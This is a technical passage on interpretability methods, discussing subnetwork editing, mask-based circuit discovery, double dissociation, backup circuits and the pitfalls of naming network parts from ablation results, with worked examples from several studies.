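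Equal data is the hardest condition to meet because the methods use different kinds of data. The emoticon edit needed no labelled examples, but it needed a full decomposition of the model, which takes a great deal of unlabelled text and computation. The curvature edit used about 20 million tokens of unlabelled text, as well as labelled examples of memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. A fair test would give every method the same labelled examples and unlabelled text, and would separately report the resources used for any decomposition.

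### Training only the chosen subnetworks

Editing and fine-tuning can also be combined, as in the proposal by Chrisman and colleagues to train a model only along selected subnetworks:

$$W' = W + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i v_i.$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen subnetworks, $v_i$ are their directions, and training adjusts only the distances $\delta_i$. An adapter for three subnetworks therefore has only three trainable numbers. This leaves it little freedom to pick up accidental patterns from a small dataset, which is a good reason to expect fewer side effects.

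But restricting the directions can also make side effects worse, if the chosen ones are inefficient. Suppose moving along a direction produces the intended change at a rate $s$ and causes an off-target divergence of $\tfrac12 \kappa \delta^2$. Reaching an intended change of size $t$ takes a distance of $t/s$, so the off-target divergence is

$$\frac{\kappa\, t^2}{2 s^2}.$$

If changing a subnetwork did a tenth as much damage as fine-tuning per unit of squared distance, but was only a quarter as effective per unit of distance, it would have to move four times as far to have the same effect and would cause 1.6 times as much damage.

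Nobody seems to have published this experiment with the subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues' method finds. The closest is Goodfire's experiment, which made a model forget German by training the masks of 16 VPD pieces. Changing a mask moves the weights along that piece's direction, so this was the same kind of training with 16 adjustable numbers. Restricting the training to those numbers didn't by itself protect other languages.

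Other work restricts training to part of a network without first determining what that part computes. *LoSiA* (2025) selects the weights to which the new task is most sensitive, trains those, and repeats the selection during training. It reports less forgetting than other efficient fine-tuning methods. This is encouraging, but the selection doesn't measure whether other tasks use the same weights.

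*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) first runs full fine-tuning to see which weights change, then starts again and trains only those. The second model matches or beats the first. The weights were selected because they moved, so the result is little evidence about whether they form a unit with its own function. *What Broke & Why* disputes that there is a distinct subnetwork in such cases. In its runs, no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights, and it describes the update as many tiny, diffuse shifts.

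The proposal takes its directions from the weights before training, so after longer training they may no longer belong to the behaviour they were chosen for. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can preserve what a circuit does while changing which attention heads take part in it. Someone who trains along fixed subnetworks for long enough may therefore need to decompose the model again partway through to check the directions.

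## Does a specific effect prove that the subnetwork does what it is named for?

Researchers usually name a subnetwork after the inputs the network handles worse when they remove it. If deleting one piece makes the network worse at units in CSS code and at little else, they call it the piece for CSS units. Such a specific effect is direct evidence that the network, with all its other parts in place, needs the piece for those inputs. The name also implies that the piece computes something about CSS units, which needs more evidence because quite different computations could produce the same pattern of damage.

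### Double dissociation

An effect can look specific just because one task is more fragile than another. Suppose a network's score for the right answer beats the runner-up by 0.5 on task 1 and by 3 on task 2. If removing a part lowers the right answer's score by 1 point on both tasks, the network gets task 1 wrong but still gets task 2 right. Almost every part would then look specific to task 1.

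Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, studied a network of 24 small modules that sorted images into ten classes. In one version, with half of all possible pairs of modules connected, the intact network recognised frogs and horses about equally well. Removing almost any one module severely damaged its recognition of frogs, but most removals did not severely damage its recognition of horses. Naming each module after the class most damaged by its removal would therefore produce many frog modules and hardly any horse modules.

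The usual safeguard is a *double dissociation*, a concept from the study of brain damage. Removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing part B harms task 2 but not task 1. Fragility can't explain both results, because if task 1 were simply easier to break, removing B would have harmed it too. Csordás and colleagues showed one half of this pattern when they deleted the weights for one sum and the network could still do the other.

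### Two rules in one network

The odd-one-out experiments by Lepori and colleagues amount to a search for double dissociations. Besides "inside" and "contact", the researchers used a third image rule, that each image contains the right number of shapes. Each network had to apply two of the three rules. They also made two text versions. In one, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the fourth had either a plural subject or a plural verb. The other did the same with a pronoun and its antecedent, the noun it refers to.

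For each pair of image rules, they trained three copies of ResNet50 and three of Wide ResNet50, both standard image classifiers. For text they used BERT-Small, a language model with four layers. Nearly all of these networks scored above 99%, although one ResNet50 reached only 75.9%. They left out a vision transformer (ViT) because none of the configurations they tried got above 86%.

To find the weights for "inside", they trained a mask on a version of the task in which only that rule mattered. Each mask value was $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusted $s$ while $\beta$ grew, which pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1.

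Lepori's group plotted the gap between accuracy on the target rule and accuracy on the other rule, and tested whether it differed from zero. When they kept only the masked weights, the gap was significant in all 16 combinations of network, task and rule. When they deleted those weights instead, it was significant in only eight.

| Network | Rules | Significant gap after deleting the first rule's weights? | After deleting the second rule's? |
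|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | inside, contact | no | no |
| Wide ResNet50 | inside, contact | no | yes |
| ResNet50 | inside, number | yes | yes |
| Wide ResNet50 | inside, number | no | no |
| ResNet50 | contact, number | yes | no |
| Wide ResNet50 | contact, number | yes | no |
| BERT-Small | subject, verb | yes | no |
| BERT-Small | antecedent, pronoun | yes | yes |

Only two of the eight rows have a gap that is significant at the 5% level for both rules, as a double dissociation requires. The tests are also unreliable, because each image case uses at most three independently trained networks and each text case uses six. With so few networks, this kind of test tends to understate the uncertainty. But a "no" might only mean that the sample was too small to detect a real gap.

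Lepori and colleagues conclude that many networks put the rules in separate subnetworks, but that most don't divide the task perfectly. Pretraining made the separation more reliable in BERT-Small but made no clear difference for images.

They also suggest that ResNet50 has a small, modular subnetwork for contact and a more diffuse one for number. Their counts of masked weights don't fit this very well. In two of the three networks, the contact masks contained 6 to 8 million weights, whereas the number masks contained 0.2 to 0.7 million. Deleting so few weights may have left enough of the number computation in place.

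### Can a mask create the separation it finds?

A mask can choose among millions of weights, so it might assemble a computation that the network never performs. Suppose an output equals

$$4x_1 - 4x_1 + 2x_2,$$

where the 4 and the −4 are separate weights. The intact network's output doesn't depend on $x_1$ at all. But a mask that keeps only the first weight gives $4x_1$, a perfectly good detector of $x_1$. Deleting that weight leaves $-4x_1 + 2x_2$, which differs from the original output on exactly those inputs where $x_1$ isn't zero. The "subnetwork for $x_1$" works alone and has a perfectly specific effect when removed, although $x_1$ made no difference to the original network.

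Lepori and colleagues checked for this by training the same masks on networks with random weights. This could still produce a subnetwork that followed the target rule and not the other one, so a gap between the two rules when only the subnetwork is kept is weak evidence about what a trained network does. When the subnetworks were deleted instead, the random ResNet50s fell to chance on every task, and the random BERT-Smalls often had a gap in the wrong direction. Most of the deletion results for trained ResNet50s and BERT-Smalls differed significantly from these. The exceptions were ResNet50 on both rules of the inside–contact task and on the number rule of the contact–number task.

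This control is useful but easier to pass than it looks. A random network hasn't learned the task, so an intervention can't reduce its performance much. The control doesn't test whether a mask could make the two rules look separate in a trained network that mixes them.

The researchers also tuned the settings only for the trained networks. For each trained network and rule, they tried 24 combinations and kept the one that gave the largest gap after deletion on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks, which therefore never had the same chance to produce a large gap. Because the researchers kept only the settings with the largest gap, the main result shows that *some* mask can separate the rules, not that masks usually do.

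Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) think it "very unlikely" that learned masks in general would withstand adversarial ablation, which can remove just part of each weight outside the subnetwork. In the example above, leaving half of each deleted weight gives $2x_1 + x_2$, which no longer responds only to $x_1$.

They expect this but don't report testing anyone's masks. It seems plausible, because mask training ends with every weight either kept or removed, and nothing requires the outputs to stay correct when weights are only partly removed. Their own 14-piece circuit for closing a bracket failed in this way once a search could choose how much of the other pieces to remove.

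### A circuit found on one task may do others

A mask that captures real structure may still get too narrow a name, because it is trained on just one task. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string A B unchanged, and "repeat" returns A B A B. For each operation, they learned a mask over the model's activations and replaced every activation outside the mask with its average on that operation. They then tested each resulting circuit on the other operations.

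| Circuit learned for | Accuracy on its own task | Accuracy on "copy" |
|---|---|---|
| copy | 99% | 99% |
| echo (copy, then add the last symbol again) | 93% | 83% |
| repeat | 86% | 90% |
| swap (exchange the first and last symbols) | 94% | 65% |
| shift (move the first symbol to the end) | 95% | 16% |
| reverse | 96% | 0% |

The "repeat" circuit is better at copying than at repeating, but the "copy" circuit scores 0% on "repeat". This makes sense if repeating a string uses the machinery for copying it plus something more. The name "prepend" suits its circuit even less. The "prepend" task is to take two strings and put the second in front of the first, and the circuit scores 73% on that but 88% on returning the first string alone.

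A circuit's success on another task is more informative than its failure. When Mondorf and colleagues moved a circuit to a new task, they kept the average activations from the original one. Some of those averages may have continued to signal "reverse" when the input specified "copy", so the "reverse" circuit's 0% on "copy" doesn't show that it lacks what copying needs. The researchers also checked the method on transformers compiled from known programs, where it recovered every neuron of four circuits. This is evidence that the method can find a circuit, but each program had its own network, so the check didn't show whether the method can tell two operations apart.

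All these tests keep a circuit and discard the rest of the model. They don't measure how much worse the model would copy if someone *deleted* the "repeat" circuit. Deleting it would probably hurt copying somewhat, unless the model has another way to copy.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether damaging a part reveals its function, using a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated an early microprocessor running three video games, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors" would misdescribe them, because they perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game.

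As Jonas and Kording point out, a microprocessor's transistors aren't dedicated to particular games. They carry out simple functions, such as parts of addition, which any program can use. Breaking such a general part can still affect only one game. Suppose one game adds two numbers, each 15 or less, and gets a total above 15. This requires a carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. If another game never needs that carry, breaking the circuit for it would stop only the first game. Breaking a different part might stop only the second, so even a double dissociation wouldn't show that either part is dedicated to one game.

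The text experiments by Lepori and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem. They looked for a subnetwork that checks whether the subject is singular or plural. In all of their sentences the subject is the second word, as in "the farmer near the parent is old", so a subnetwork that only checks the second word would pass every test equally well. They acknowledge this and say it doesn't matter for their purpose, which was to find out whether a network separates two computations, whatever those are. That is fair, but it does matter for anyone who wants to call the result a "subject" subnetwork.

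An ablation supports one description over another only to the extent that they predict different damage. If $r$ is the result and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the descriptions, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_2)}.$$

For the descriptions "checks the subject" and "checks the second word", this ratio is 1 on every sentence in the dataset, no matter how specific the effect is. It would be far from 1 on "the architects' farmer smiles", where the second word is plural but the subject is singular.

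### The "deer" module

Ennis and colleagues also built a version of their network in which one central module is connected to the other 23, and those 23 aren't connected to one another. It classified 62.6% of the test images correctly. When they removed module 9, the network mainly lost the ability to classify deer. When they removed module 18, it never labeled an image "cat" or "dog", did much worse on horses, birds, cars and ships, and labeled most animals "deer".

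The separate effects of removing modules 9 and 18 don't prove that module 9 signals "deer" and module 18 signals "not deer". If the modules did this, removing both should have roughly restored the network's recognition of cats and dogs. Instead, the two kinds of damage largely added up. The network still never answered "cat" or "dog", and it answered "airplane" more often. It answered "deer" about as often as it normally would, but recognised only 254 of the 1,000 deer.

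Deleting only the weights from module 18 to the network's outputs was enough to stop it from answering "dog" or "cat". The researchers infer that the extra "deer" answers were a by-product, because the network had to answer something else. The wrong answer a network gives most often after an ablation may therefore have nothing to do with what the missing part computed.

The "deer" label for module 9 has better support, since deleting the module's connections to the answers also made the network lose its ability to recognize deer. But the weights inside each module were random and stayed fixed during training, which set only the connections between modules, from the image and to the answers. Module 9 therefore contains a random computation that the rest of the network came to use for deer. "Deer module" is a reasonable description of its role in this network, but not of what its internal weights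 compute. Ennis and colleagues leave open whether the same module would take on this role if they trained the network again.

The name a module gets can also depend on which of its weights someone removes. Removing the image input to module 10 made the network classify images as airplanes too often, while removing the module's internal weights made it especially bad at recognising airplanes.

### Backups

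Removing a part can also have no effect even though the part does what its name suggests. Suppose a primary part adds $p = 4$ to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds $\text{ReLU}(4 - p)$, which is 0 as long as the primary part works. Removing the primary part sets $p$ to 0, so the backup adds 4 and the score stays the same.

| Removed | Primary adds | Backup adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
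| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half of the primary | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The primary | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The backup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither part seems to matter until both are gone. Partial ablation doesn't help in this case, because the backup makes up any shortfall.

Backups can also make a general part look specialised. Suppose the primary part serves tasks 1 and 2, but the backup works only on task 2. Removing the primary part then harms only task 1. The effect is perfectly specific, but the obvious name, "the part for task 1", omits the part's role in task 2.

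Horse recognition in the densely connected network may be a real example of redundancy. Some combination of modules must recognise horses, yet no single module seemed necessary. In the version with the central module, accuracy stayed above 50% for more than half of the modules when each was removed on its own. That could mean other modules compensated, or just that many modules contribute little.

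How a network is trained affects how much of this to expect. Lepori and colleagues sensibly avoided dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, because it makes networks more robust to losing a subnetwork. A network trained with dropout might therefore implement both rules separately and still fail their deletion test.

Removing parts in pairs would expose a single backup, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parts. The 24 modules have 276 pairs, while the 9,972 working pieces of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed have about 50 million.

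### Tests that go further

Ablation can miss a subnetwork that has a backup, so it is natural to also test whether the subnetwork is sufficient by itself. However, the random networks show that training a mask to pass this test can succeed without finding anything the network uses. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Module 9 works on signals from the central module, so it would presumably recognise no deer by itself.

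Partial ablation can also test whether a subnetwork serves only task 1. If it does, removing a quarter, a half and then all of it should do increasing damage to task 1 and leave task 2 unaffected each time. The masks in the odd-one-out experiments would be easy to test this way, since one can multiply the masked weights by any number between 0 and 1. If the damage were specific to task 1 only at full deletion, that would suggest the mask was tuned to that setting.

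Rewiring tests the *content* of a subnetwork more directly, because it requires predicting a behaviour that the original network didn't have. Vigouroux and Sharkey's exchange of "np" and "pd" was a test of this kind. A similar test of module 9 would exchange its connections to the answers "deer" and "frog". If the module's state on deer images identifies them as deer, the network should then label many of them "frog". If the module instead raises the score for "deer" on every image, the exchange should make "frog" a more common answer on all images.

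Testing on new data is the simplest check and often the most revealing. A fourth game would probably have shown that the Donkey Kong transistors weren't only for Donkey Kong. New data would also expose a lookup table of invented weights. According to Lepori and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues found that a subnetwork that solves one portion of a dataset of commands or mathematics problems often fails on another. Someone who had tested such a subnetwork only on the first portion could easily have named it after an operation it performs on only some inputs.
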